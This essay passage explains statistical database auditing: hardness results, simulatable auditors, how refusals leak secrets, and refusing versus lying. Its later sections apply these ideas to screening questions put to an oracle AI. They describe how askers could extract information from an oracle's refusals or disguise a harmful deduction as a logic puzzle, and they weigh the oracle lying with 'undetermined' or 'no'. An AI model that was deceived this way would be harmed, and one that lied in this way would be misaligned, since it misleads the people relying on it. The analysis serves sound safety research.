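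Even without an exact test, a log could still help identify suspicious askers. Adam and Wortmann report a 1983 proposal by McLeish that the auditor look at the pattern of a user's queries. In her model, each query specifies some of the bits that describe a record and leaves the others open. She calculated the proportion of open bits that gives the least information per query on average, and argued that a user who stays close to it is probably trying to compromise the database. For a hospital record described by 17 bits, that would be about 14 open bits. The study was preliminary, and an honest researcher who likes broad questions might show the same pattern. An oracle's operator would need a different measure, and would have to find out how many honest askers it flagged.

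## How hard is it to compute whether a set of answers gives a secret away?

The matrix test is fast and exact for totals, but only if each secret could be any real number. Many of the facts people most want to hide are yes-or-no, such as whether a patient has a disease. Computer scientists have proved that no fast test can always be right for yes-or-no secrets unless P = NP, which nearly all of them believe is false.

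### Secrets that can only be 0 or 1

Suppose a clinic records a 1 for each patient who has tested positive for an infection and a 0 for everyone else, and gives out counts for groups. If the count for two patients is 2, both must be positive, because the only possible values are 0 and 1. The matrix test does not detect this compromise because it treats the values as any real numbers, which could be 1.3 and 0.7.

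Shmatikov gives a less obvious example with four patients and three counts:

x + y + w = 1
y + z = 1
x + z = 1

The last two equations mean that x and y are equal, so the first becomes 2x + w = 1. If the values could be any real numbers, this wouldn't determine them, since x could be 0.3 and w 0.4. But each value must be 0 or 1, and x can't be 1 because 2x would be too large. So x and y are 0, and w and z are 1. The three answers reveal all four patients' results, although no combination of the rows isolates any one patient.

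The matrix test also uses only the membership of each group, not the answers. That is not enough here, because a count over twenty patients is usually harmless but reveals all twenty results if the answer is 0 or 20. Shmatikov concludes that the auditor should take the actual values into account.

An auditor could list every possible set of results, cross out those that don't fit the answers, and check whether any patient has the same result in every remaining set. For four patients there are 16 sets. Each extra patient doubles the number, so for 300 patients there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

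### Why nobody expects a fast method

Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved in *Auditing Boolean Attributes* (2000) that deciding whether a set of counts determines anyone's yes-or-no value is coNP-hard. They published a fuller version in 2003.

To prove that a patient's result is still secret, the auditor can produce two complete lists of results that fit all the answers, one with the patient positive and one with the patient negative. Anybody can check the two lists quickly. Problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs of this kind make up the class NP, which includes many problems in scheduling, packing and logic. To prove that the answers reveal the patient's result, the auditor has to show that no list with the other result fits, and nobody knows a short way to do that in general. Problems whose "no" answers have short, quickly checked proofs make up the class coNP, and a coNP-hard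 problem is at least as hard as every problem in coNP.

If a method always solved a coNP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, then every problem in NP could also be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

The usual way to prove that a problem is hard is to show that a known hard problem can be translated into it. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) do this in a few lines in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*, using a puzzle called 1-in-3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide, given a list of triples of people, whether some people can be chosen so that every triple contains exactly one of them. If 1 means "chosen", each triple becomes a count whose answer is 1. They then add one more person, who is in none of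 the triples, and ask whether the answers fix his value. If the puzzle has a solution, he could be 0 or 1. If it has none, no database fits the answers, and under their definition his value then counts as fixed.

This proof relies on contradictory answers, which an honest database never gives because its records are consistent with every answer. The proof can avoid this problem by adding the extra patient, Tate, to every group and supposing that he is positive and everybody else is negative. Every count is then 1. If Tate were negative, the other patients' results would have to solve the puzzle. The answers therefore reveal that Tate is positive exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so an auditor that could always detect this quickly could also quickly decide whether the puzzle has a solution.

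Here is a case with four other patients:

| Patients counted | Answer |
|---|---|
| Evans, Ford, Gill, Tate | 1 |
| Evans, Ford, Hart, Tate | 1 |
| Evans, Gill, Hart, Tate | 1 |
| Ford, Gill, Hart, Tate | 1 |

If Tate were negative, each triple of the others would need exactly one positive patient. That is impossible, because one triple would leave out a lone positive patient, and with two or more positive patients, some triple would contain at least two. So Tate is positive. The matrix test misses this because fractional values, such as 0.4 for Tate and 0.2 for each of the others, also fit the answers. After the first two answers, Tate's result would still have been secret, because Evans could have been the only positive patient.

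Anyone can check by hand whether a set of answers gives a secret away when the database covers only five patients. With several hundred patients in irregular groups, every known method can take too long to be practical on some cases.

### An easy case and a cautious auditor

The check is easy if every count covers an unbroken run of patients, for example in order of age, and Kleinberg and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for it. This case is simpler because the auditor can use the running total of positive patients, which rises by 0 or 1 at each patient. Each answer fixes how much the total rises between two points. If one of the first three patients is positive and three of the first five are, the total has to climb from 1 to 3 in two steps, so the fourth and fifth patients are both positive. The auditor needs to find the most and the least that the total can rise at each patient.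 This is the same kind of problem as finding the shortest route through a road network, which has well-known fast solutions.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the problem becomes hard again if the ranges have two dimensions, as in a count of patients aged 30 to 39 who earn between $40,000 and $60,000. Analysts often ask for such statistics, so the easy case covers little of what they want.

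Their other algorithm works for any groups and never reveals a secret, but it refuses some harmless queries. It uses each patient's trace, which is the list of answered queries that include the patient. If a positive patient and a negative patient have the same trace, swapping their results would leave every answer unchanged, so the answers can't reveal either result. The auditor therefore sorts the patients into sets with identical traces and answers a new query only if every set would still contain at least one positive and one negative patient.

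Suppose the count for the first and second patients is 1, and a user asks for the count for the second and third, which is also 1. The three patients' results could be 0, 1, 0 or 1, 0, 1, so answering would be safe. The auditor refuses anyway, because the three patients would have three different traces.

The losses grow quickly with random queries, because each one includes about half of each set and so roughly doubles the number of sets. Each set needs at least two patients, so 1,000 patients can form at most 500 sets. If every query splits every set, a ninth query would make 512 sets, so the auditor can answer at most eight, which is too few to be much use. The matrix test would permit nearly 1,000 random totals of 1,000 salaries, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because that test is unsafe for yes-or-no data.

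### Maxima, medians and mixtures

Queries that ask only for maximums are easy to audit. Shmatikov uses three values to illustrate a test by Kleinberg and colleagues. The larger of the first and second is 9, and the larger of the first and third is 4. The first value can't be more than 4, so the second must be 9. Either the first or the third is 4, but the answers don't show which. In the test, each person's upper limit is the smallest answer among the queries that include that person. The answers reveal a person's value if, for some query, that person is the only member of the group whose limit equals the answer.

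Totals of real numbers are also easy to audit, but Francis Chin proved in 1986 that auditing a mixture of totals and maxima is NP-hard. Suppose two people's bonuses add up to 1 and the larger one is 1. Then one person received 1 and the other nothing, so the two answers have turned real numbers into yes-or-no values. A user who did this for enough pairs of people could then ask for totals that give the auditor the same problem as in Tate's clinic.

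Jonsson and Krokhin studied the general case, allowing any finite set of possible values and any kind of answer that can be written as a condition on those values. To find out whether the answers fix somebody's value, an auditor can try each possible value in turn and see whether any database with that value fits the answers. Jonsson and Krokhin proved, in effect, that no method is fundamentally faster. The audit can be done in polynomial time if and only if each of these trials can.

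Some of their results are surprising:

| Statistic released | Possible secret values | Difficulty of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Maxima only, or minima only | Any finite set of numbers | Polynomial time |
| Maxima and minima together | 0 or 1 | coNP-complete |
| Totals or arithmetic means | 0 or 1 | coNP-complete |
| Medians | 0 or 1 | coNP-complete |
| Whether a total is odd or even | 0 or 1 | Polynomial time |
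| Geometric means | 0 or 1 | Polynomial time |
| Geometric means | 1 or 2 | coNP-complete |

A coNP-complete problem is coNP-hard and also in coNP. The matrix test works again for odd and even totals if the auditor uses arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. The difficulty of auditing a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n values, depends on which two values are possible. If they are 0 and 1, the mean is 1 when everybody has a 1 and 0 otherwise, and the auditor can handle such answers by elimination. If they are 1 and 2, the product doubles with every 2 in the group, so the mean gives away the number of 2s and is as hard to audit as a count.

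Partial compromise can be harder to detect than full compromise. Jonsson and Krokhin show that when a secret can take at least three values, there are kinds of answer for which an auditor can quickly check whether the secret's value has been fixed exactly, but can't quickly check whether it has been narrowed down to two possibilities. If the secret can take only three values, narrowing it down to two means ruling out just one.

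The sharp division between polynomial time and coNP-complete originally rested partly on a conjecture about constraint satisfaction problems, where the task is to decide whether some choice of values meets a list of conditions. The conjecture was that every such problem with a fixed, finite set of values and kinds of condition is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete. By 2008 there was a proof for up to three possible values, and in 2017 Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently proved the rest. The audit is therefore either solvable in polynomial time or coNP-complete for any finite list of permitted kinds of answer.

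An auditing method that runs in polynomial time can still be too slow. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* says earlier methods take too much computation when an auditor has to stop users from narrowing real-valued secrets to a small range.

### Askers who reason with probabilities

People also draw conclusions that are likely but not certain. *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin, 2017) gives the example of a malicious researcher, Mallory, who uses a hospital database to find out whether a patient, Carl, has lung cancer. Carl hasn't agreed to share his diagnosis, but Mallory can see that he smokes and who his parents are. In the paper's deliberately simple model, everybody has a 5 per cent baseline chance of cancer, smoking adds 25 percentage points, and each parent with cancer adds 15.

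| What Mallory has learned | Probability that Carl has cancer |
|---|---|
| Carl and his father smoke, and his mother doesn't | 35.25% |
| His mother has cancer | 49.5% |
| His father has cancer too | 60% |

The hospital requires Mallory's confidence to stay below 50 per cent. The answer about the mother, taken alone, doesn't break this rule for Carl, but the answer about the father does, although neither query mentions Carl's health. Refusing every query about a patient's relatives would also protect Carl, but Guarnieri and colleagues point out that this would make the system unusable for honest researchers.

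The auditor Angerona keeps an estimate of each user's beliefs and updates it after each answer. The operator describes those beliefs in a language based on ProbLog, which combines logical rules with probabilities. Calculating a probability from an arbitrary ProbLog program is #P-hard, even if the rules stay fixed and only the data grow. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a puzzle like 1-in-3-SAT, and therefore at least as hard as finding out whether the puzzle has a solution.

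Angerona avoids this by accepting only "acyclic" programs, for which the calculation takes polynomial time. If each fact is drawn as a point and each direct influence as a line, an acyclic program has no closed loops, even when the direction of influence is ignored. Carl's family has no loop, because his smoking and his parents' diagnoses all lead to his own diagnosis and nowhere else. Adding a sister would create one, from the mother to Carl to the father to the sister and back to the mother. The calculation for a loop that small is easy to do by hand, but the polynomial-time guarantee no longer applies.

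The guarantee also depends on the operator's description of what users believe. Guarnieri and colleagues acknowledge that finding out exactly what attackers know and can do is an open problem.

### Checks that no program can always make

Some checks are impossible, however much time the auditor has. An administrator who wants to approve queries before seeing any data needs to know whether a query would ever give the same results as a forbidden one. If queries can freely combine "and", "or", "not", "some" and "every", no program can decide in all cases whether two of them always give the same result.

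Consider a query that returns Dodd's salary if the database meets some complicated condition, and returns nothing otherwise. It returns nothing for every database only if no database could meet the condition. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide, for every condition, whether some database meets it, even if all databases are finite. The difficulty goes away once the administrator has the actual database, because she can run the query and see what it returns. It also goes away if there is a fixed, finite list of possible entries, as in Angerona, although checking every possible database could take far too long.

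Work on SQL, the standard database language, shows a milder form of the same contrast between possible and actual data. Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2007) compared two ways to audit a batch of already answered queries. Syntactic auditing, which doesn't depend on the particular data, seemed more desirable to them but is NP-hard. Semantic auditing, which uses the data, takes polynomial time.

### What hardness means for an oracle's screen

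None of these theorems is about oracle AIs, but they imply that a screen for questions to an oracle can't be fast, exact and completely general. People could ask a general-purpose oracle for counts of positive patients. A screen that was exact for every possible question would have to be exact for those too, so it would be at least as hard to compute as the clinic's audit. If the oracle can also supply programs, there is a further limit, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever do a particular harmful thing.

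A coNP-hardness proof shows only that some cases are hard, and typical ones may be easy. Engineers routinely use solvers on problems related to 1-in-3-SAT with many thousands of variables, for instance to check chip designs. An asker could construct hard cases on purpose, but the screen could refuse any question it couldn't check within a time limit. Like the auditor that compares traces, it would then be safe but would sometimes refuse harmless questions. The theorems don't settle whether it would refuse too many questions in practice.

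Even when auditing is hard, an asker may be able to deduce the secret easily, because the auditor has to rule out every possible deduction and the asker needs only one that works. He also chooses the questions, so he can plan them around a deduction he already knows how to make. Wang, Wijesekera and Jajodia (2003), in *OLAP Means On-Line Anti-Privacy*, found that users could easily uncover individual records using only permitted range totals over several attributes. Kleinberg and colleagues found that auditing yes-or-no data becomes hard when the ranges are two-dimensional. Finding such attacks doesn't need much ingenuity either, since *QuerySnout* (2022) describes a program that automatically finds combinations of queries that reveal a chosen person's sensitive attribute. An asker might also get a capable oracle to make the deduction for him by presenting it as a logic puzzle with the names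 removed.

A more basic difficulty is that every theorem in this section assumes a list of possible secrets and an exact definition of compromise, and most questions to an oracle have neither. Guarnieri and colleagues had to write down a probability for each influence on a patient's health to protect one kind of diagnosis. Nobody has a comparable description of "a complete harmful procedure", or of how much an explanation in ordinary English contributes to one.

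Without that description, neither the hardness results nor the fast algorithms and their guarantees apply to such questions. A person or program that judges the questions may be right most of the time, but the operator can find out how often only by testing. Exact auditing remains possible for an oracle that answers a narrow set of formal questions, such as totals from a fixed payroll, where the operator can write down all the unknowns.

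## What does a refusal reveal?

An auditor can check every query exactly and still give secrets away, because a user can work out why it refused. If it refused only because of what the secret values are, the refusal reveals something about them. But when the payroll auditor withholds the men's total from an analyst who already has the total for all professors, the refusal reveals nothing about anybody's pay, because the auditor would have withheld the total whatever the men earned.

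*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) shows this with three secret numbers. A user asks for their sum, and the auditor answers 15. The user then asks for the largest. It can't be less than 5, because the sum would then be less than 15. If it were more than 5, the answer wouldn't determine any of the numbers, so the auditor would give it. For example, if the largest were 7, the numbers could be 7, 5 and 3 in any order, among many other possibilities. If the largest is exactly 5, all three numbers must be 5, so the auditor refuses. The user can work through the same cases, so he can infer from the refusal that all three numbers are 5.

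An auditor that looks at the true answer before deciding whether to refuse can leak information through the refusal, so running an offline auditor before each release doesn't make a safe online one. *Denials leak information* (2013) is the fuller journal version of a paper on this problem by Kenthapadi and colleagues.

### Attacks that use refusals

A user who expects refusals can plan his queries around them. Kenthapadi and colleagues describe such an attack on an auditor that answers queries about maximum values and refuses only when the true answer would reveal somebody's value. Suppose the values are bonuses and no two are equal. The attacker randomly divides the employees into groups of four. He asks for the highest bonus in each group, and for one group the answer is $9,000. He then asks for the highest among the first three people in that group. If the fourth person has the $9,000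 bonus, the true answer is lower and would reveal this, so the auditor refuses. If not, the answer is $9,000 again, and the attacker goes on to ask about the first two.

| Who has the highest bonus | Query about the first three | Query about the first two | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth person | Refusal | Not needed | The fourth person's bonus |
| Third person | $9,000 | Refusal | The third person's bonus |
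| First or second person | $9,000 | $9,000 | Nobody's bonus |

All four people are equally likely to have the highest bonus, so on average the attacker learns one bonus in half of the groups, or an eighth of all the bonuses. In a company of 1,000 people, he would learn about 125 bonuses with at most 750 queries. Four is the best group size for this attack. With groups of g people, he learns (g − 2)/g² of the bonuses on average, which is 1/9 for groups of three and 3/25 for groups of five.

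Yes-or-no data are even more exposed. In an attack that Kenthapadi and colleagues adapt from a 2003 paper by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim, the user asks for the number of positive patients in each neighboring pair: the first and second, the second and third, and so on. A count of 0 or 2 would reveal both results, so the auditor refuses. A count of 1 doesn't reveal which patient is positive, so the auditor gives it. Either way the user finds out whether the two results are the same. Here is the attack on six patients, of whom only the third and fourth are negative:

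| Patients counted | True count | Auditor's response | What the user deduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | Refusal | Same result |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | Different results |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | Refusal | Same result |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 1 | Different results |
| 5 and 6 | 2 | Refusal | Same result |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 and 6 are positive, 3 is negative |

After five queries, only two sets of results are possible, and every patient who is positive in one is negative in the other. One more count is enough to choose between them. The auditor allows that count because it considers only the answers it has given, not its refusals, and based on those answers any two of the three patients could be the positive ones.

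The cautious auditor of Kleinberg and colleagues, which compares traces, has the same weakness. Its answers never reveal a patient's result, but its refusals can. Suppose that only the fourth and fifth of five patients are positive. A user asks how many of the five are positive, and the auditor answers 2. The user then asks how many of the first and second patients are positive, and the auditor refuses because the two have the same result. It refuses a query about the first and third for the same reason. The user now knows that the first three patients have the same result. Since only two patients are positive, those three must be negative and the other two positive.

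Some refusals do no harm until the auditor answers a later question. Shmatikov gives an example, which he credits to Nissim, with three values between 0 and 100. The auditor has to stop users from learning any value to within 1. A user asks for the sum of the first and second values, and the auditor refuses. It would do this only if the sum was extremely low or extremely high, so both values are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third, and the auditor answers 50. This answer would be safe on its own, but it rules out a second value of 99 or more. The first two values must therefore be between 0 and 1, and the third between 49 and 50.

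### Deciding without the true answer

Kenthapadi and colleagues' solution is a simulatable auditor. It decides whether to refuse based on the earlier queries, the answers it gave, the new query, and general facts about how the data are distributed, provided the user knows them too. It may not use the records or the true answer to the new query. Shmatikov defines such an auditor using a simulator, a second program that makes the same decisions without access to the database.

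The user could run the simulator himself, so he can work out whether the auditor will refuse a query before he sends it. The refusal therefore can't change what he believes about the data. Some auditors use random numbers, which makes their decisions harder to predict. Their refusals are still uninformative, because the probability of a refusal is the same for every database that fits the earlier answers.

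A simulatable auditor can consider every answer that fits the log and refuse if any of them would cause a compromise. After giving the sum of 15, it would always refuse to give the largest number, because 5 is a possible answer. After giving the highest bonus in a group of four, it would always refuse to give the highest among three of them. The user would learn nothing from either refusal.

The matrix test for totals is already simulatable, because it uses only the membership of each group. Maxima are harder because there are infinitely many possible answers. Kenthapadi and colleagues prove that the auditor needs to try only each earlier answer, one value between each neighboring pair of earlier answers, one value below them all and one above. After ten different answers, that makes 21 candidates. The auditor is still useful for ordinary requests. For example, a company could release its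 highest bonus overall and the highest in each department, as long as every department has at least two people.

Operators can accidentally make an auditor's refusals leak information again. Suppose the auditor refuses any query it can't check within a time limit, as suggested in the last section. If the check starts from the true answer, the time it takes may depend on that answer, and so may the refusal. Checking every possible answer avoids this but takes longer. For a count over 20 patients, the auditor has to check 21 answers (0 through 20), and each check may already be a hard problem.

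With a shared log, refusals can instead leak information about other people's queries, because a user who hasn't seen those queries can't predict every refusal. The records stay safe, because even somebody who had read the whole log couldn't deduce a protected value. For example, if the college's auditor refuses to give the total salary of all staff, a user can infer that earlier answers have come close to isolating somebody, and therefore that other people have been asking about nearly everyone.

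The largest difficulty with this approach is that it fails completely for yes-or-no secrets. Any count could be zero, which would reveal that everybody in the group is negative. An auditor that refuses whenever a possible answer could reveal a secret must therefore refuse every count. Totals of numbers with known limits have the same problem, since any total could be the lowest or highest possible.

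### Compromise as a change in probability

Kenthapadi and colleagues get around this with a probabilistic definition of compromise, which also covers partial compromise. It assumes the data come from a known distribution. The auditor divides the range of possible values into equal intervals. Before any queries, each person's value has some probability of being in each interval, and every answer may change that probability. A compromise occurs if, for any person and any interval, the ratio of the new probability to the original is below 1 − λ or above 1/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.2, the ratio has to stay between 0.8 and 1.25.

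For example, suppose that two bonuses are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and that the intervals are 10 wide. A user who learns that the two add up to 40 knows that neither is more than 40. The probability that the first bonus is between 0 and 10 rises from 10 to 25 per cent, and the probability that it is between 90 and 100 falls to zero. This is a compromise, although the user doesn't know either bonus.

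The definition doesn't require that a compromise never happens. The operator chooses a number of queries, T, and a risk, δ. The auditor passes if no user, however he chooses his T queries, has more than a δ chance of causing a compromise. A count of 20 patients is no longer dangerous merely because it might be 0 or 20. If each patient is equally likely to be positive or negative, those two answers together have a probability of about two in a million. (A count of 15 would still be a compromise, since each patient's chance of being positive would go from 50 to 75 per cent, so the groups have to be larger than that.)

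For totals, the auditor decides on a new query as follows:

1. It draws a large number of random datasets that fit all the answers so far.
2. For each of them, it calculates what the answer to the new query would be.
3. It works out whether that answer would change anybody's probabilities too much.
4. If more than a tiny fraction of the datasets lead to a compromise, it refuses. Otherwise it looks up the true answer and gives it.

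The auditor doesn't use the real dataset in the first three steps, so a refusal doesn't depend on it. The permitted fraction is tiny because the T queries share the total risk. If the operator accepts a 1 per cent risk over 100 queries, each query can use only about a hundredth of that, or one in 10,000. The auditor therefore has to draw tens of thousands of datasets to measure such a small fraction.

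Suppose a user asks for the total of 1,000 bonuses from the same distribution. The total will usually be within about 900 of 50,000, and a total 900 away changes the probability of any interval by only about 5 per cent. To break the limits with λ at 0.2, the total would have to be more than four standard deviations from 50,000, which happens in fewer than one dataset in 10,000, so the auditor answers. It answers even when the real total is that extreme and the answer causes a compromise, because refusing only in those cases would reveal that the total is extreme.

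The guarantee depends on how well the assumed distribution matches what the user already knows. A user who knows that a particular employee had an excellent year starts with different probabilities, so the auditor's calculations don't describe what he can learn.

### Losing fewer answers

Simulatable auditors refuse many queries whose true answers are harmless. In the example with the sum of 15, revealing the largest number is dangerous for only one of infinitely many possible databases, but the auditor refuses the query for all of them.

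A 2008 method called simulatable binding is meant to recover some of these answers. It lets the data affect the auditor's refusals but limits what the user can infer from them. In the example, the auditor could refuse whenever the largest number is 6 or less. A refusal would then reveal that none of the three numbers is more than 6, and therefore that none is less than 3. That doesn't determine any of them exactly, and the user still gets the largest number in every other case. In its inventors' experiments, the method clearly improved on simulatable auditors for maxima and totals. But a rule like the one in the example protects only against the type of compromise it was designed to prevent. If learning a number to within three were also a compromise, the threshold of 6 would be too low.

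*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes another approach, in which the auditor works out everything that a refusal reveals, adds this to its record, and checks later queries against that record. It can handle sums, maxima, minima and deviations together, using convex optimization, a branch of mathematics with fast general methods. In Shmatikov's example, this auditor would record that the first two values are both near 0 or both near 100, and so would identify a second answer of 50 as dangerous.

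Keeping a record isn't enough when a single refusal reveals everything, as in the example where the sum is 15. The only remedy in such cases is to also refuse some questions that would be harmless to answer, and the operator has to decide how many.

### Refusing at random

One popular suggestion is to refuse a few harmless questions at random. The forum question *What's the name for that plausible deniability thing* describes this as consistently refusing "some random sample of totally normal questions", so that a refusal carries no information. A reply there calls it "Glomarisation", after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to raise a sunken Soviet submarine and about which it would neither confirm nor deny anything.

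Refusing a few harmless questions at random doesn't stop refusals from revealing information about the answers. Suppose an oracle AI is asked 1,000 yes-or-no questions. For 100 of them the true answer is a dangerous "yes", and the system always refuses. For the other 900 the answer is a harmless "no", and the system refuses 20 per cent of them at random, which is 180. Of the 280 questions it refuses, 100 have a dangerous answer, so a refusal raises the probability of a "yes" from 10 to 36 per cent.

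If the system makes a new random choice each time, the asker can repeat the question:

| Refusals in a row | Dangerous questions left | Harmless questions left | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 1 | 100 | 180 | 36% |
| 2 | 100 | 36 | 74% |
| 3 | 100 | 7.2 | 93% |

The system could store its first decision and repeat it, but this works only if it can recognize the same question in different words. Even a single refusal is informative unless the system refuses a large share of the harmless questions. To keep the probability that the answer is "yes" after a refusal below 15 per cent, it would have to refuse about 63 per cent of the harmless questions.

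Refusing all of them is the only way to keep the probability at 10 per cent. The forum post *Glomarization FAQ* reaches the same conclusion without arithmetic. Its author won't lie. He has urinated in public, and he imagines the police asking him about it. If he refuses to answer but truthfully denies killing anyone, robbing a bank and selling drugs, the police will know which accusation is true. So he has to refuse to confirm or deny any of them.

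### Refusing or lying

Researchers who study logical databases found the same problem independently. These databases store facts and answer yes-or-no queries about them, so the secrets are statements rather than numbers. In 1983, Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet investigated when a refusal reveals a secret. They compared several rules for refusing and worked out which are safe if the user knows nothing about what the system is hiding. They proved that one rule is safe even if the user knows exactly which information is secret.

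If a refusal is to reveal nothing about the true answer, the decision to refuse can't depend on that answer. The auditor, which this literature calls a censor, has to refuse if either a "yes" or a "no" would reveal a secret when combined with what the user already knows. This is the same idea as a simulatable auditor.

The system could also lie. *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2002) compares refusing, lying and a combination of the two in a single framework. It distinguishes secrets that must stay hidden whether they are true or false from "potential secrets", which are harmful only if they are true. For example, a hospital might want to hide that Carl has cancer but not mind if people learn that he doesn't.

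Studer (2020), in *No-Go Theorems for Data Privacy*, proves two general limits. The first is about systems that never lie and whose answers don't depend on future queries. Such a system can have at most two of the following properties:

- It protects every secret.
- It refuses only when the true answer would reveal a secret.
- Its responses always leave it possible that none of the secrets is true.

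The proof takes a single query. Suppose a statement is secret and true, and a user asks about it. The system can't confirm it, because that would reveal the secret, and it won't deny it, because that would be a lie. So it refuses. If the statement weren't true, the system could safely have said so, and the second property would have required it to. The refusal therefore shows that the statement is true, which breaks the third property. In Studer's formal definitions a refusal has no content, so this system still counts as protecting every secret. Only the third property rules out this leak. Simulatable auditors give up the second property.

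His other theorem concerns systems that never refuse, and therefore have to lie. He assumes that the user believes every answer, since otherwise there would be no point in asking. The proof uses three queries, as in the following example. Suppose a company is about to dismiss both Dodd and Irons and wants to keep both dismissals secret. An employee asks whether Dodd will lose her job if a merger goes ahead. The system says yes, which is safe because the merger might not go ahead. The employee asks whether Irons will lose hers if it doesn't, and the system again says yes. He now knows that at least one of them is leaving, but not which. Then he asks whether the merger is going ahead. If the system says yes, he concludes that Dodd is leaving, and if it says no, he concludes that Irons is, so the system reveals a secret even if it lies.

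A lying system therefore has to protect the statement that at least one of the secrets is true, as well as each secret separately. In the example, it would have to start lying earlier, at the second query. That isn't always possible. Studer points out that a hospital would have to hide that a patient has any disease at all, which everybody already assumes about people in hospital.

| Method | When the system withholds the truth | What it requires |
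|---|---|---|
| Refusing | When "yes" or "no" would reveal a secret | Users who accept refusals even when the true answer is harmless |
| Lying | When the true answer would show that at least one secret is true | Users who believe every answer and don't already know that one of the secrets is true |
| Both | It lies if only the true answer is dangerous, and refuses if both answers are | Users who believe every answer they get |

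The combined method doesn't need to protect the statement that at least one secret is true, because it can refuse when it has no safe answer. In the merger example, it would refuse the third query. Its refusals are uninformative because it refuses only when "yes" and "no" are both dangerous, regardless of which is true.

A database may also not know the answer. In *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases*, Biskup and Weibert (2005) construct auditors of all three types for this case. In *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, they ask whether the system can safely admit that it doesn't know. They find that it has to refuse more often than first seems necessary, because users can otherwise reason about why it refused. Suppose a personnel database mentions criminal convictions only for employees who have them, and has to keep those convictions secret. If it refuses queries about these employees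 and says "I don't know" about everyone else, a refusal reveals a conviction. The database therefore has to refuse in both cases, even though "I don't know" seems to reveal nothing.

### The clause about disruptive answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a clause under which the oracle refuses if its answer would be very disruptive. Its refusals therefore depend on the true answer, like those of the auditors that Kenthapadi and colleagues attacked. None of the papers on refusals discusses this clause, so what follows is an inference.

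The problem is worst for yes-or-no questions. Suppose somebody asks whether a bank will run out of cash this month. A "yes" would be disruptive because depositors would rush to withdraw their money, while a "no" would be harmless. If the oracle obeys the clause and refuses, everyone who knows about the clause can infer that the answer is "yes". Depositors may be able to infer this too if the operators have published the questions in advance, as the same authors suggest.

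The operators could apply the rule from logical databases and have the oracle refuse if either reply would be disruptive. It would then refuse this question about every bank, and its refusals would reveal nothing. But applying this rule doesn't require an oracle, because a person reading the question can see that a "yes" would be disruptive and reject it before it goes to the oracle.

A clause that has the oracle refuse when its answer would be disruptive is more useful when people can't foresee the disruption. Suppose a farmer asks whether a new fertilizer is safe to store in a rusty tank. No screener would think of rejecting that question. If the oracle refuses it, the farmer can infer that rust and the fertilizer react in some dramatic way. Screening only the question would miss this danger, but refusing because of the answer reveals that there is something surprising. That may be acceptable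 here, since the farmer probably should know not to use the tank. In other cases, knowing that a surprise exists could itself be dangerous.

Two other ways of hiding a disruptive "yes" don't work much better. The oracle could reply "undetermined", one of the three replies that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom would allow. This is a lie if the oracle knows the answer, and it hides a "yes" only if the oracle often can't determine the answer to other questions. Suppose a "yes" has a 10 per cent probability and always gets the reply "undetermined", and the oracle can't determine the answer to 2 per cent of the other questions. The reply then raises the probability of a "yes" to 85 per cent. The oracle could also reply "no" in every case. If askers knew about this policy, they would learn nothing from a "no", and if they didn't, the oracle would be deceiving the people who rely on it.

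Refusing a "how" question is safer than refusing a yes-or-no question, because the answer is much longer than one bit. If somebody asks how to make a certain poison from household products and the oracle refuses, he may learn that there is a way, but not what it is. Studer describes a father who asks his daughter who broke a toy. She knows her brother did it but doesn't want to betray him or lie, so she refuses to answer. The father can infer that she knows who broke it, because otherwise she could have said she didn't know, but he still doesn't know who it was.

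Knowing that a method exists can matter, however. In August 1945 the world learned that an atomic bomb worked. Other governments then knew that a program of their own could succeed, though not how to build a bomb. An asker can also combine refusals. Suppose the oracle refuses when a method exists and says "there is no way" when none does. The asker can then ask whether the poison could be made without heating, without a particular product or in less than an hour, and learn more about the method from each response.

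The operators can prevent this by refusing every question about making poisons from household products, whether or not a way exists. But then the oracle can no longer tell a manufacturer that its products are safe to keep under the same sink.

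## Can inexact answers protect the secret?

Instead of refusing queries, a database can answer all of them with a small error. Suppose the engineering department adds a random error, typically around $20,000, to each salary total. An analyst who repeats the earlier subtraction will then usually get a figure between $71,000 and $185,000 for the woman's pay, instead of exactly $128,000.

But if the database draws a new error every time, he can send each query 400 times and average the answers. The errors mostly cancel, and the difference between the two averages will usually be within $3,000 of her pay. The database can stop this by storing each error and reusing it when the same query is repeated, though he may then find other wordings that describe the same group.

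In a 2003 paper, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim treated the problem more generally, assuming only that no error in the database's answers is larger than some limit. They asked how large that limit has to be to keep most of the records secret. To answer this, they designed reconstruction attacks, which rebuild most of a secret dataset from many answers, even inexact ones.

### Asking about every group

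Their database holds one secret bit for each of n people, like the clinic's test results. A query names a group and asks how many of its members are positive. The answer can be wrong by up to E in either direction.

The attacker asks for the count in every possible group, then looks for a complete list of results whose count for each group is within E of the answer he received. The true list meets this condition, so at least one such list exists. Dinur and Nissim proved that any such list is wrong about at most 4E people.

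To see why, take a list that fits and consider the patients it wrongly shows as negative. The attacker doesn't know who they are, but he has asked about every group, including this one. All its members are really positive, so the true count is the size of the group, while the count on the list is zero. The database's answer is within E of both numbers, so they differ by at most 2E, and the group has at most 2E members. The same argument, with the two counts reversed, works for patients the list wrongly shows as positive, so the list contains at most 2E mistakes of each kind.

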